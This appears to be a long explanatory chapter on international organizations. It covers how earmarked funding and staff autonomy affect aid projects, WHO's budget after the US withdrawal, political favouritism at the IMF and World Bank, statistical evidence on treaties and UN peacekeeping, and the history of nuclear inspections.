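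### What earmarks do to projects

Earmarks can make one organization work like many small contractors. Each team has its own donor to satisfy, its own reports to write and its own next grant to find. If a drought makes an irrigation project pointless, the staff may need the donor's permission to spend the money on food or wells instead. Work that no donor has chosen, such as keeping good accounts or preparing for an unlikely emergency, has to compete for whatever unearmarked money is left.

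Heinzel, Cormier and Reinsberg (2023), in *Earmarked Funding and the Control–Performance Trade-Off in International Development Organizations*, tested whether earmarking harms performance. They studied 7,571 projects that the World Bank and four other development lenders approved between 1990 and 2020, comparing projects that had any earmarked money with those paid for entirely from core funds, which the organization can allocate itself. Each organization's own evaluators had graded how well its staff designed and supervised the project, on a scale from 1 to 6.

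The table shows how much higher or lower the grades of earmarked projects were. All figures except the Caribbean Development Bank's are adjusted for country, sector and year of approval.

| Organization | Projects compared | Difference in grade | Statistically clear? |
|---|---|---|---|
| World Bank | 6,246 | −0.07 | Yes |
| Asian Development Bank | 832 | −0.03 | No |
| International Fund for Agricultural Development | 251 | +0.20 | No |
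| African Development Bank | 179 | −0.39 | Yes |
| Caribbean Development Bank | 14 | −0.18 | No |

The World Bank's loss is small, equivalent to one project in 14 dropping by a full grade while the rest stay the same. The loss is in the quality of the staff's work. Heinzel and colleagues found no clear difference in whether projects achieved their aims.

The effect on costs is much larger. Using supervision spending on 3,093 World Bank projects, they estimated:

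cost of supervising an earmarked project ÷ cost of supervising a core-funded one = e^0.4257 = 1.53

An earmarked project costs about 53% more a year to supervise than a comparable core-funded one. The extra spending may help explain why the grades fall so little. In investment projects, Bank staff seem to make up for some of the damage by putting in more time. They have less room to do this with loans that go straight into a government's budget, and grades appear to drop more for those loans, although the estimates for the separate types of loan are not statistically clear.

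The effect also depends on how the donor contributes. When a donor financed part of a project alongside the Bank, costs still rose but grades did not fall. This arrangement involves less paperwork than giving the Bank money to manage on the donor's behalf, so the result suggests that the conditions attached to the money do more harm than having several donors.

### Whether donors earmark because organizations work badly

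Poor performance might cause earmarking, rather than the reverse, if donors earmark because they don't trust an organization to spend money well. Heinzel and colleagues note that donors who care more about performance tend to be more interested in earmarking, which gives this objection some support.

However, it does not easily explain their main result. They compared projects within the same organization, and if an organization's core is badly run, its core-funded projects should suffer at least as much as its earmarked ones. Donors also do not reserve earmarks for weak organizations. The World Bank was among the highest-rated organizations in Lall's data, yet donors' special-purpose funds were involved in about 80% of its traditional investment loans. The Dutch and Swedish contributions of the 1960s likewise came from governments that wanted the UN to expand.

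A better version of the objection is that donors may earmark money for different kinds of projects, such as political favourites that would have gone badly however they were funded. Heinzel and colleagues tried to address this. Because donors prefer some types of World Bank loan to others, they predicted whether a project would have earmarked money from how common earmarks were among loans of the same type that year, and then compared grades using that prediction. The estimated loss rose to 0.47 points, seven times the corresponding simple estimate.

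This larger figure is hard to trust. The method works only if a loan type's popularity with donors is unrelated to project quality except through earmarking. When applied to costs, it also gives an implausible estimate of 3.06, which implies that earmarked projects cost about 21 times (e^3.06) as much to supervise. The simple comparisons are more believable, although they may still partly reflect donors' choices.

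Donors also have reasons to earmark that are unrelated to performance. Parliaments and auditors want to know what their country's money achieved, and a government can point to a school it paid for but cannot trace its share of a common budget. Surveys have found that taxpayers in donor countries also prefer earmarks.

Without earmarking, an organization may receive less money. Core funding for development organizations stayed fairly stable after 1990, while earmarked funding grew from almost nothing to about half of the total. Graham expects that a shift back to core funding would probably shrink the total. In 2018, UN members adopted a Funding Compact under which donors would give a larger share of flexible money and agencies would become more open and efficient. The unearmarked share of voluntary funding has fallen since then.

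An organization that refuses earmarks could therefore do better work on fewer projects. The effect in the World Bank figures is too small to make that trade clearly worthwhile. But the figures cover only individual projects, and Heinzel and colleagues suspect that earmarks do more damage to an organization as a whole. For example, a project's grade would not reflect a lack of funding for work between projects.

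### Discretion in the field

Staff can have flexible money and still have little freedom to use their judgement, because managers who fear for next year's budget may demand numbers from the field to show politicians. *When Reporting Undermines Performance* (Honig 2019) examines how this affects projects. Its data cover more than 9,000 projects in 140 countries between 1994 and 2013, run by nine agencies including the World Bank, the Asian Development Bank and the national aid agencies of Britain, Germany and Japan.

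Project staff, the agencies' evaluation units or outside evaluators graded each project from 1 to 6. One agency's 4 may not mean the same as another's, so Honig examined how far each agency's grades fell when it worked in less stable countries, rather than comparing agencies' average grades. He also examined whether grades fell less at agencies with more autonomy.

He measured autonomy on a scale from 0 to 1, using surveys of how donors gave aid. Agencies scored higher if they delivered money predictably, did not require recipients to buy from particular countries, and relied on recipient governments' own systems. The scores agreed fairly well with the opinions of aid experts in a separate survey (a correlation of 0.73).

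The comparison below is between a country about as stable as Armenia was in 2014 and one about as unstable as Nigeria was that year.

| Agency | Predicted fall in project grade |
|---|---|
| Lowest autonomy in the data | More than 0.5 points |
| Highest autonomy in the data | About 0.06 points |

These are the extremes, and the gap between more typical agencies is smaller, though still statistically clear. Honig attributes the gap to field staff learning things that headquarters cannot. A field officer who hears that a minister is about to lose his job can start working with civil servants who will stay. But if she must follow a fixed plan and meet fixed targets, she cannot use this information and has little reason to look for it.

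Honig checked where the agencies worked and in which sectors, and found no sign that more autonomous agencies chose easier projects in unstable countries. The bigger weakness is that the study covers only nine agencies and gives each a single autonomy score for the whole period. The score also combines secure funding with freedom for field staff, so the results cannot show how much either contributes by itself.

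Honig's case studies show how funding and decisions on the ground can be connected. In the mid-2000s, the American aid agency USAID and its British counterpart DFID tried to help South African municipalities manage their accounts, bills and debts. USAID officials worried constantly about Congress, which by one estimate earmarked almost three quarters of the agency's budget. DFID had a stable budget and strong support in Parliament.

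USAID's trainers travelled to many municipalities, held sessions and recorded how many people came. One person involved called this counting "bums on seats". Even people who ran the project saw little sign that the sessions worked. DFID placed advisers in municipalities for two or three years and let them set the goals they reported on. Some advisers changed how their municipality worked, and officials found it harder to ignore them. DFID's project was no great success either, and the evidence comes largely from interviews. Still, the difference appeared in a relatively stable country, where Honig would expect discretion to matter less.

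Tight control is sometimes the right choice, because field staff can be corrupt, biased or wrong, and targets work well when they closely match the goal. According to Center for Global Development material on Honig's wider study of over 14,000 projects, autonomy matters more in fragile states, and more in some kinds of work than in others. A manager can check from a distance whether a contractor has built a road, but not so easily whether a ministry has become more competent.

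Evidence of this kind may not persuade donors to loosen their control. Honig later wrote for the Center for Global Development that he had expected his 2018 book, *Navigation by Judgment*, to help by demonstrating the problem, but he found that aid workers and managers already understood it. They still had to produce figures for the politicians who controlled their budgets. Secure funding can also be temporary. Honig had described stable support for DFID, but Britain merged the department into its foreign ministry in 2020.

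### The World Health Organization after the American exit

WHO members saw the danger of relying on earmarked money before the latest crisis. In 2022 they decided to raise dues to half of the core budget, to give staff money they could plan with and move between programmes. Members approved a first 20% increase in dues for 2024–25 and another for 2026–27 (WHO, 2025).

The second increase was contentious. China, which paid the largest dues after the United States, said members had reached no consensus on increases after 2024–25 (Ravelo, 2025, *WHO pleads for 20% funding increase as some countries push back*). Health Policy Watch reported that China asked the secretariat to study several smaller or larger increases before members decided. Even governments that gain from an independent budget would prefer others to pay more of it.

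The United States began its withdrawal in January 2025 and completed it a year later. The European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) puts the resulting shortfall at $1.3 billion, or 18% of WHO's previous budget. The withdrawal also cancelled out the rise in dues. Health Policy Watch's *China’s 2026 WHO Fee Could Match US Levels Today* reported that dues for 2026, including the 20% increase, would bring in $692.9 million with the United States and $537.4 million without it. The first figure implies what WHO would have received if nothing had changed:

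dues with the United States and no increase = 692.9 ÷ 1.2 = $577 million

dues without the United States, after the increase = $537 million

The remaining members thus agreed to pay a fifth more but did not take over the American share, so WHO could still expect about $40 million a year less than under the old rates with the United States paying. WHO staff called their method of calculating the new dues the "78% model", and $537.4 million is 78% of $692.9 million.

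Two years of dues at this level come to about $1.07 billion, or 26% of the reduced $4.2 billion budget for 2026–27. Health Policy Watch reported 40% after the Assembly's vote, probably using a different definition of the dues or the budget. Both figures are below WHO's target of 50%, and cutting the budget raises the percentage without bringing in any money.

WHO lacked the income to fund even the smaller budget. When members approved it in May 2025, WHO was $1.7 billion short, according to eNCA's *WHO restructures, cuts budget after US withdrawal*. By November it had raised some of this but still needed $1 billion, according to Free Malaysia Today's *WHO says still needs another US$1bil for next budget* (2025). WHO had 9.4% fewer staff by December 2025, according to Health Policy Watch, and in June 2026 the European Parliamentary Research Service reported staff reductions of 25% and suspended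 programmes.

Higher dues would have softened the blow but not prevented it. The American share of dues was 22%. If dues had already covered half of the budget, losing the United States would have cost WHO at least this much:

0.5 × 0.22 = 11% of the budget

Any voluntary money from the United States would have added to the loss. Dues prevent any one member from choosing how the staff spend its contribution, but a government owes them only while it remains a member, and it may pay late. To protect itself against losing a large payer, an organization needs a lower limit on any one member's share, or enough reserves to cover a few years without that member's money.

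### Income from lending and informal influence

The International Monetary Fund (IMF) covers its running costs with interest on its loans and income from investments, so it does not have to ask donors for money each year. Members provide the capital that it lends to governments in financial trouble, but no government can shut down a programme by withholding an annual contribution. The IMF's income falls when few countries need to borrow. In 2008, after several years of low lending, it cut hundreds of jobs.

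The United States, the IMF's largest shareholder, holds about a sixth of the votes, enough to block major decisions that require 85%. In *Controlling Institutions* (2011), the political scientist Randall Stone argues that its informal influence matters more. Most of the time, the staff apply the IMF's ordinary rules, and other members benefit from a fairly impartial lender. But when a country that matters to Washington is in crisis, American officials can press the management for a quicker loan or easier conditions. Other members tolerate this because they want the United States to stay committed to the IMF.

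One way to look for such favours is to see what countries receive while they sit on the UN Security Council. Ten of its 15 members serve two-year terms and cannot stand again immediately. Many get their seats because it is their turn in the region, not because their economies have improved. Yet earlier research, reviewed in the working paper of *The Costs of Favoritism* (Dreher, Klasen and colleagues, 2010), found that these members are more likely to get an IMF loan while they serve, and that the loan comes with fewer conditions. They also get between 10% and 25% more World Bank projects. The apparent reason is that powerful governments want their votes.

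Dreher and colleagues then asked whether politics made World Bank projects worse. Their working paper uses more than 8,000 evaluations, covering 1975 to 2006. Bank staff evaluated their own projects, and the Bank's separate evaluation office directly audited about 35% of them. Both groups rated 73% of projects satisfactory. The researchers compared projects approved while a country held a temporary Council seat with other projects, including those approved for the same country at other times.

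On average, they found no clear difference. This does not show that political favours are harmless, because politics probably accounted for only about 10% of the projects approved for Council members. If those projects were 30 percentage points less likely to succeed than the rest, the average success rate would fall by only three points (0.10 × 30), which could be hard to detect given the other differences between projects.

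The difference was much larger in countries with risky debts. The final version, by Dreher, Klasen and colleagues (2013), covers about 6,000 projects and also found harm only where a country was economically vulnerable. Chicago Policy Review's *The Hidden Costs of Development Aid* gives its figures. The harm became statistically clear when at least 21% of a country's debt was short-term, so lenders could soon demand it back. At 40%, a project approved during a Council term was nearly 15 percentage points less likely to get a satisfactory rating.

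A government short of cash may want the loan more than the project, and the Bank may find it hard to insist on reforms when major shareholders want the country's support. The working paper has some evidence for this. Heavily indebted Council members did not get a larger increase in projects than other members, so the problem probably lay in which projects they requested or how they carried them out.

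The working paper also analyzes the Bank's two main lending arms separately. The pattern was clear for the arm that raises most of its money on financial markets. For the other, which relies heavily on donors to finance cheap loans to the poorest countries, the estimate was in the same direction but too uncertain to count as a finding. This may be because poorer countries have less political leverage and this arm has less money to lend. Raising money outside donor budgets did not keep politics out of the Bank's lending.

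The table sets out the protection that each kind of income gives.

| Main source of money | Can one payer decide how staff use it? | How the organization can lose it |
|---|---|---|
| Earmarked contributions | Yes | The donor stops giving |
| Unearmarked voluntary contributions | Not formally | The donor stops giving |
| Dues | Not alone | A member leaves or does not pay |
| Interest and fees | Not through the payment itself | Fewer countries borrow or buy services |

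An independent budget lets an organization keep specialists between crises, move money when conditions change and spend less time reporting to individual donors. It can also keep the organization working during a dispute with a large member, as long as no single member supplies too much of the income. But it doesn't reduce a large member's votes or its private access to management. To limit those, the other members need rules on who appoints the leaders and who can overrule the staff, and must be willing to defend those rules when a powerful government wants an exception.

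## Estimates of what treaties and peace missions change

A project grade measures how well an organization's staff did one job, but not whether an international commitment leads governments to torture less, trade more or give up weapons. Researchers have estimated effects of that kind for dozens of treaties and for UN peacekeeping. The results are discouraging for most treaties and surprisingly good for peacekeeping, though both depend on how researchers handle the selection problem.

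### The pooled record of treaties

The broadest evidence is a 2022 synthesis by a team led by the health law scholar Steven Hoffman. As Hoffman recounts in Democracy Without Borders' *Most existing international treaties do not work, study concludes*, the team searched 11 databases, went through 24,096 records and found 224 studies that numerically estimated a treaty's effect. Only 82 gave enough detail to combine, according to Nautilus' *Do International Treaties Work?*, an interview with his co-author Mathieu Poirier. The final analysis covered 53 treaties.

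*Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, by Poirier and Hoffman, reports that only trade and finance treaties consistently had their intended effects. Treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime issues and security had no measurable effect overall. The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, the forerunner of the WTO, was associated with less child labour, while the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child was associated with more.

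The team also compared four kinds of provisions for holding states to their promises, as defined in Down To Earth's *More harm than good*. Transparency provisions require states to share information, oversight provisions allow monitoring, complaint provisions let someone rule on grievances, and enforcement provisions allow sanctions. Outside trade and finance, enforcement provisions were associated with better results, while the other three made no clear difference. Trade and finance treaties worked equally well with or without enforcement, perhaps because a country can usually raise its own tariffs when a partner does.

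The small number of treaties behind each comparison is a reason for caution about concluding that a new treaty must have penalties and that monitoring is a waste of time.

| Subject of the treaties | Treaties evaluated | With enforcement provisions |
|---|---|---|
| Trade and finance | 20 | 9 |
| Environment | 5 | 2 |
| Human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime issues and security | 28 | 0 |

Outside trade and finance, only two of 33 treaties had enforcement provisions, and both were environmental. Anything else unusual about those two would look like an effect of enforcement. Because neither was a security treaty, the synthesis has no direct evidence on whether penalties would improve one, and security treaties are only a small part of its sample.

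The result for oversight is also weaker evidence against verification than it seems. Oversight under most human rights treaties consists of a committee reading governments' reports about themselves, rather than inspectors taking measurements. Almost none of these treaties had penalties, so under the earlier model of detection and consequences, we would expect little benefit from monitoring, however good it was.

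### Problems with pooling

Combining studies works best when they measure roughly the same thing, as when medical researchers pool ten trials of one drug on one disease. Here the team pooled treaties on subjects as different as torture and tariffs. The plan for the research, *International law’s effects on health and its social determinants* (Hoffman, Hughsam and colleagues, 2016), said the team would combine studies liberally and then look for reasons why results differed. This is defensible for a first survey of the field, but an average near zero can hide a treaty that helped and another that did harm.

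To put the results on one scale, the team converted them to Z-statistics:

Z = estimated effect ÷ standard error

The standard error measures how uncertain an estimate is, and it shrinks as researchers collect more data. Suppose two studies each find that a treaty cut pollution by 2%, with a standard error of 1 percentage point in one and 0.5 in the other, which has more data. Their Z-statistics are 2 and 4, although the estimated effect is the same. A high Z-statistic may therefore reflect a large effect or just plentiful data, and governments have kept detailed trade figures for decades.

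The effects of human rights treaties are hard to measure because the standard for recording abuses changes over time. In *Respect for Human Rights Has Improved over Time*, Fariss (2014) argued that groups such as Amnesty International now search harder and in more places, and count more acts as abuse. A government that behaves as it did thirty years ago may therefore get a worse rating today. After he adjusted for the rising standard, states that had ratified the UN Convention against Torture had better records than other states, whereas earlier studies had found that they had worse ones. The Convention on the Rights of the Child is also hard to assess because nearly every country has joined it, which leaves hardly any countries outside it for comparison.

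Another explanation for the harmful results, from Poirier and Hoffman, is that repressive governments sign human rights treaties to win diplomatic credit and face few consequences when they break them. Each explanation could be true of different countries, but neither is enough to conclude that the children's convention caused child labour.

Effects were also larger when few countries had negotiated the treaty, possibly because large conferences weaken the text until everyone can accept it. They were largest around the time of signing, much smaller at ratification and absent once the treaty entered into force. Poirier and Hoffman suggest that the negotiations themselves change how governments behave. But the same pattern would appear if governments changed their policies for other reasons and signed afterwards. Political scientists had already found that governments did this with a promise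 to the International Monetary Fund.

### A promise to the IMF

Countries promise not to restrict payments for ordinary international transactions, such as imports, when they accept Article VIII of the IMF's treaty. A government short of foreign currency may be tempted to break this promise by stopping residents from buying dollars. The IMF does not directly reward countries for accepting the article or punish them for declining.

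In *International Law and State Behavior*, Simmons (2000) estimated that signing a legal promise not to restrict payments reduced the chance that a country would restrict them by up to 27 percentage points, after adjusting for the differences between countries that she could measure. The records run from 1967 to 1997 and cover up to 133 countries. Signatories restricted payments in 26% of yearly observations (350 of 1,354), compared with 76% for other countries (1,326 of 1,746). Part of that 50-point gap reflects other differences between the two groups. Simmons explained the effect of signing by arguing that a government that has made a legal promise has more to lose with investors if it goes back on its word.

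To see how such an adjustment works, suppose 100 countries have signed a treaty and 100 have not, and the two groups have different mixes of stable and fragile economies.

| | Signatories: number and share restricting payments | Non-signatories: number and share restricting payments |
|---|---|---|
| Stable economies | 80, of which 10% | 20, of which 20% |
| Fragile economies | 20, of which 50% | 80, of which 70% |
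| All countries | 100, of which 18% | 100, of which 60% |

The raw gap is 42 points. Comparing stable economies with stable ones gives a gap of 10, and comparing fragile ones with fragile ones gives 20. The average effect for the countries that signed is then:

(0.8 × 10) + (0.2 × 20) = 12 points

This calculation is right only if nothing else separates the groups. In *Do treaties constrain or screen?*, von Stein argued that the groups also differ in their governments' commitment to open markets, which no dataset records. The IMF also encourages countries to sign once they have removed most of their restrictions. About four years before signing, the share of future signatories that restricted payments fell from 70% to 31%. After adjusting for measurable differences, von Stein could not distinguish countries in the last four years before signing from countries that had already signed.

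She used a statistical model with two linked parts, one predicting which countries sign the treaty and the other which restrict payments. If countries that signed despite a low predicted chance also restricted payments less often than predicted, she counted the difference as an effect of hidden traits rather than of the treaty. She concluded that signing did little by itself.

Simmons and Hopkins (2005), in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties*, replied that a treaty can both screen governments and constrain them. Governments that expect to keep a promise are more likely to make it, but circumstances change, and having signed may stop them from breaking it in a later crisis. They also argued that a treaty may influence behaviour before signing, because a government that intends to sign may lift its restrictions early to make sure it can cope without them.

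Their reanalysis also showed that von Stein had changed several things besides the correction for hidden traits. These are the estimates for countries that had last restricted payments one year earlier:

| Method | Estimated effect of signing |
|---|---|
| Simmons's original model | About 27 points |
| Von Stein's model without its correction for hidden traits | 16 points |
| Von Stein's model with the correction | 13 points |

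The correction for selection removed only about three of the 14 points. Most of the rest came from different ways of accounting for the time since a country's last restriction, and Simmons and Hopkins accepted that both were reasonable. They also found that one variable in von Stein's model predicted signing almost perfectly, which makes estimates from that type of model unreliable.

They preferred matching, which pairs each signatory with a similar country that has not signed and drops countries that have no good partner. This makes the result depend less on the choice of formula. Their matched estimates were close to Simmons's original ones. However, matching can only pair countries on recorded traits, so it does not address von Stein's concern about hidden commitment. Her method does, but it relies on strong assumptions about traits nobody can observe.

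The promise probably restrained some governments in the first year or two after they lifted restrictions, when they were most tempted to reimpose them, but nobody has settled by how much. In von Stein's model, the effect was about one point for countries that had gone two years or more without restrictions.

### The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty

The same problem is harder to solve for the 1968 Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which all but five members promise not to acquire nuclear weapons. Most of the states that made this promise had no plans to build any. In *Do Arms Control Treaties Work?*, Fuhrmann and Lupu (2016) used states' records of joining other treaties to estimate each state's unobserved inclination to accept such commitments, then compared members with non-members that had similar estimated inclinations. They found that members were still less likely to pursue nuclear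 weapons.

This improves on comparing members with all outsiders, but a state's attitude to nuclear weapons may differ from its attitude to treaties in general. A government with a hostile neighbour might readily join trade and environmental agreements and still have strong reasons to want a bomb.

CSIS's *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?* describes two ways Fuhrmann and Lupu believe the treaty works. It gives states better information about one another, which makes cheating riskier, and it affects politics inside member states. According to the article, only North Korea has withdrawn, and no country has produced nuclear weapons while subject to the treaty and its safeguards. The treaty requires members to accept inspections, and the histories of those inspections are better evidence of how it works than membership statistics.

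Other researchers have found less favourable results. CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT's Effect on Nuclear Proliferation* cites Fuhrmann and Lupu's count of 13 quantitative studies, of which six found less proliferation among treaty members and seven found mixed results or no significant relationship. The article also discusses whether statistics can identify the treaty's effect at all.

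One reason for doubt is that very few countries have ever tried to build a bomb. Suppose that 4 of 180 members have started weapons programmes, compared with 2 of 20 outsiders:

members: 4 ÷ 180 = 2.2%

outsiders: 2 ÷ 20 = 10%

Countries outside the treaty appear more than four times as likely as members to seek nuclear weapons. If historians decide that one of these countries' programmes was purely civilian, the group's apparent rate halves to 5%. Real datasets follow countries over many years, which adds observations but very few new weapons programmes.

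Members and outsiders also influence each other. If a country trusts that the treaty will keep its neighbours from building a bomb, it has less reason to build one, even if it never joins. A comparison between members and outsiders would then miss some of the treaty's benefit. Military alliances and controls on nuclear exports also changed over the same decades. Fuhrmann and Lupu's result makes a real effect more plausible, but its size is still very uncertain.

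### Two rules for oil tankers

A better comparison would be between two rules that applied to the same governments at the same time. The treaties against oil pollution from ships happened to include such rules, and Ronald Mitchell used them to test which kind works.

After a tanker unloads, it needs weight to stay stable, so crews used to fill the empty cargo tanks with seawater. The water mixed with oil left on the tank walls, and the crew pumped the mixture overboard before taking on the next cargo. A 1954 treaty limited how much oil this water could contain near coasts. Amendments adopted in 1969 also capped the total for a voyage at one part in 15,000 of the ship's cargo capacity. For a tanker carrying 150,000 tonnes, the cap was:

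150,000 ÷ 15,000 = 10 tonnes

If 0.4% of the cargo had stuck to the tanks, the crew had 600 tonnes of oil to deal with. They could let the oil separate from the water and keep it on board, but this took more time and care than dumping it at night.

Many tankers went on breaking the discharge limit, and catching them was very difficult. An aircraft might spot a slick, but someone had to link it to a particular tanker and show that the discharge exceeded the limit. The coastal state then usually had to pass the evidence to the ship's country of registration, which had little interest in prosecuting.

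In the 1970s, governments added equipment rules. Large new tankers had to have tanks that carried only ballast water, so that the water never touched oil. They also had to be able to wash their cargo tanks with crude oil, which removes residue so the crew can deliver that residue with the rest of the cargo. By 1991, 94% of crude oil tankers built before 1980 had at least one of the two systems, and 98% of those built after 1982 had both.

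Mitchell argues in *Regime Design Matters* that the contrast must come from the design of the rules. Both rules applied to the same countries in the same years, and both gave shipowners strong financial reasons to cheat. Selection is therefore much less of a problem here than in a comparison of members with nonmembers. Crude oil washing saved some cargo, so owners may have wanted it anyway, but they also installed separate ballast tanks, which took up space that could have carried oil.

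Ballast tanks are large, permanent and easy to check. An owner who wanted a new ship without them needed a builder to leave them out, one of the private societies that survey ships to certify it, an insurer to cover it, and officials in every port to let it trade. Each could see the problem before the ship had spilled any oil. Ports could also detain a ship that lacked the right equipment, and an idle tanker loses far more money than a small fine would cost. Mitchell (1994) emphasizes that the equipment rules worked by preventing most violations, whereas the discharge limits relied on catching and punishing them afterwards.

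The equipment rules made violations easier to detect and the consequences of being caught worse, so we cannot separate the effect of inspection from that of enforcement in this case. The case does suggest that the pooled studies' null result for oversight depends on what overseers can see. The discharge limits also came with reporting duties, but governments knew little about what happened at sea.

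Getting the better rule required power as well as good design. Mitchell (1993), in *Intentional Oil Pollution*, traces how the lead passed from Britain, which cared moderately and had limited influence, to the United States, which cared much more and had far more power over other governments. American officials could threaten to impose US equipment standards on any tanker using US ports, and most shipping countries preferred one international rule to a separate American one.

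Equipment rules also work better for some problems than others. A tanker with separate ballast tanks has little oily water to dump, so checking for the tanks is nearly as good as checking for dumping. But if a ship could easily bypass its equipment at sea, inspectors might find full compliance in port while the pollution continued.

### Peacekeeping in hard wars

UN peacekeepers are soldiers, police officers and unarmed observers whom member states lend to the organization, usually to help end a civil war or stop one from restarting. Hoffman's synthesis covers treaties but not peacekeeping missions, so its discouraging average leaves out some of the best evidence that an international organization can change what happens in the places where it works.

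Hultman, Kathman and Shannon (2013), in *United Nations Peacekeeping and Civilian Protection in Civil War*, compared monthly counts of UN personnel with monthly counts of civilians whom governments and rebels deliberately killed. They studied African civil wars from 1991 to 2008. Their model predicts the following changes when the other conditions of the war stay the same:

| Change in the mission | Predicted civilian deaths a month |
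|---|---|
| From no troops to 8,000 | From 106 to fewer than 2 |
| From no police to 200 | From 96 to 14 |

A few terrible months strongly affect averages like these, so adding 8,000 soldiers to any particular war would not reliably prevent 98% of the killings. The direction of the result is more convincing than its size, and the same researchers later found that 10,000 troops are associated with about 70% fewer battle deaths.

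More unarmed observers, by contrast, were associated with more civilian deaths. This may be because the UN sends observers where violence is about to rise, or because armed groups hurry to seize ground before a stronger mission arrives. Whatever the reason, observers could report a massacre but had no means of stopping it, while troops could sometimes block the attackers.

Comparisons of wars with and without peacekeepers probably understate the effect of peacekeeping, because the Security Council tends to send peacekeepers where peace is least likely to last. Suppose that, without peacekeepers, ten hard wars each have an 80% chance of restarting and ten easier ones each have a 40% chance. If missions go only to the hard wars and halve the risk there, both groups will restart 40% of the time, and a raw comparison will show no effect from peacekeeping.

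Fortna (2004), in *Does Peacekeeping Keep Peace?*, found that peacekeepers seemed to make little difference until she adjusted for how difficult each case was. After that adjustment, peace lasted considerably longer where they were present. Walter, Howard and Fortna (2021), in *The Extraordinary Relationship between Peacekeeping and Peace*, reviewed the statistical research that followed. They found that peacekeeping is associated with fewer deaths and a lower risk of renewed war across studies using different data and methods, even though missions go to hard cases.

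Some bias could still make missions look more effective than they are. Large missions often deploy after the parties have signed a ceasefire, and troops take months to arrive. If the fighting is dying down anyway, the growing mission will appear to be the cause. Gilligan and Sergenti (2008), in *Do UN Interventions Cause Peace?*, matched wars that had UN missions with similar wars that did not. They found that missions made peace last longer once a war was over, but did not end ongoing wars any sooner. This is compatible with the findings on civilian deaths, since troops can protect civilians without ending the war.

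The averages also include disastrous failures. During the Rwandan genocide in 1994, the Security Council cut a mission of about 2,500 people to a few hundred. The following year, a few hundred lightly armed Dutch soldiers failed to protect Srebrenica, a town the Council had declared a safe area. In both places, governments had not given the UN the troops or the authority it needed to protect people.

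Peacekeepers are also much less effective at restraining the host government than at restraining rebels. Fjelde, Hultman and Nilsson (2019), in *Protection Through Presence*, compared districts within African countries and found that nearby peacekeepers reduced killings by rebels but did not clearly reduce killings by government forces. A mission needs the host government's consent to move around the country and usually to stay there. Mali withdrew its consent in June 2023, and the UN mission, which had more than 10,000 uniformed personnel, ended its operations there by the end of the year.

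## Case histories of inspection bodies

Inspectors, like peacekeepers, usually need the consent of the government they inspect. Pooled studies of treaties provide little evidence about what inspectors achieve. Few international bodies send people or instruments to check compliance, so the best evidence comes from the histories of the individual bodies that do.

| Body | What it may inspect | Who can refuse | Who supplies information | What follows a finding |
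|---|---|---|---|---|
| International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), ordinary inspections | Declared nuclear material; other sites by special request | The state, in practice | The state, inspectors' measurements, other governments | The board can report the state to the UN Security Council |
| IAEA under the 1997 Additional Protocol | Also mines, workshops and laboratories without declared material | A state can decline to join | Fuller declarations, swabs, satellite images | The same |
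| UN inspectors in Iraq, 1991–2003 | Any site | Nobody legally, though Iraq obstructed them | Governments, suppliers, defectors | The Security Council decides |
| Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) | Declared stocks and chemical plants; any site if a member demands it | Nobody legally, but the executive council can stop a demand | States, industry, samples, witnesses | Members can suspend a state's rights or go to the Security Council |
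| Biological Weapons Convention | Nothing | There are no inspections to refuse | Annual reports from states | A member can complain to the Security Council |
| Test-ban monitors | Nothing on site until the treaty is in force | A host can switch off its own stations | A worldwide network of sensors | Governments draw their own conclusions |

### Nuclear inspections before and after Iraq

The IAEA, founded in 1957, checks that countries do not turn civilian nuclear material into weapons. Each member of the Non-Proliferation Treaty without nuclear weapons must declare its nuclear material and let inspectors compare its accounts with what is there. Inspectors count fuel rods, take samples, seal containers and review camera footage. They look for a missing "significant quantity", which the IAEA treats as roughly enough for one weapon. For highly enriched uranium, this is an amount containing 25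 kg of uranium-235, the isotope used in bombs.

This kind of audit can show that declared material is missing, but it can't reveal material the state never declared. Before 1991, inspectors visited Iraq's Tuwaitha research centre about twice a year and found the declared reactor fuel in order. Meanwhile, Iraqi scientists were working on uranium enrichment elsewhere on the site, in buildings that inspectors had no routine right to enter. Foreign intelligence agencies also missed some of Iraq's activities, according to Clawson, an analyst at the Washington Institute for Near East Policy.

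After Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991, the Security Council ordered it to give up its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and open every site to inspection. The IAEA handled the nuclear inspections, and a new body, the UN Special Commission, handled the rest. In June 1991 inspectors photographed trucks carrying enrichment equipment away from a site near Fallujah while Iraqi soldiers fired over their heads. In September Iraqi troops held a team in a Baghdad car park for four days because it would not hand back documents about the weapons programme. Within months, inspectors had uncovered weapons work that routine visits had missed for years.

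Wider access was only part of the reason. Inspectors also had satellite pictures and a defector's account, and Iraq was under sanctions that would remain until it disarmed. Few governments would accept such terms unless they had just lost a war. But some of the methods spread. A speaker at a Carnegie Endowment (2004) event said Iraq had served almost as a laboratory for inspection techniques, including using satellite imagery, analyzing environmental samples and drawing on national intelligence.

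### North Korea's refusal and the Additional Protocol

North Korea was an early test of these techniques. In 1992 it told the IAEA that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium, all in a single operation in 1990. Inspectors wiped surfaces in its laboratory with cloth and analysed the dust. Plutonium slowly changes into other elements, so chemists can estimate when it was separated. The dust pointed to several operations over several years. American satellite photographs also showed two sites that looked like hidden stores for waste from the separation.

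In February 1993 the IAEA's director, Hans Blix, asked for a special inspection of both sites. The agency's agreements with states had long allowed such requests, but it had never pressed one on an unwilling government. North Korea refused, and in March it announced that it would leave the treaty. The IAEA's board reported North Korea to the Security Council, which asked the country to reconsider but imposed no sanctions, largely because China opposed them.

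The inspectors had detected a false declaration from traces of dust but could do nothing more about it. Their finding still helped bring the United States into talks, and a 1994 deal stopped North Korea's plutonium production for eight years, while inspectors living near the site monitored it. The deal collapsed in 2002. North Korea expelled the inspectors, left the treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006.

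The IAEA's members responded to Iraq and North Korea with the Additional Protocol of 1997. A state that accepts it must also declare uranium mines, nuclear research and factories that make enrichment equipment. Inspectors can visit and take samples at places without declared nuclear material, usually with 24 hours' notice. More than 140 states now apply the protocol, but it is voluntary, so a government that is hiding nuclear work can refuse it. Iran applied it from 2003 to 2006 and again from 2016 to 2021, and stopped both times during a dispute with Western governments.

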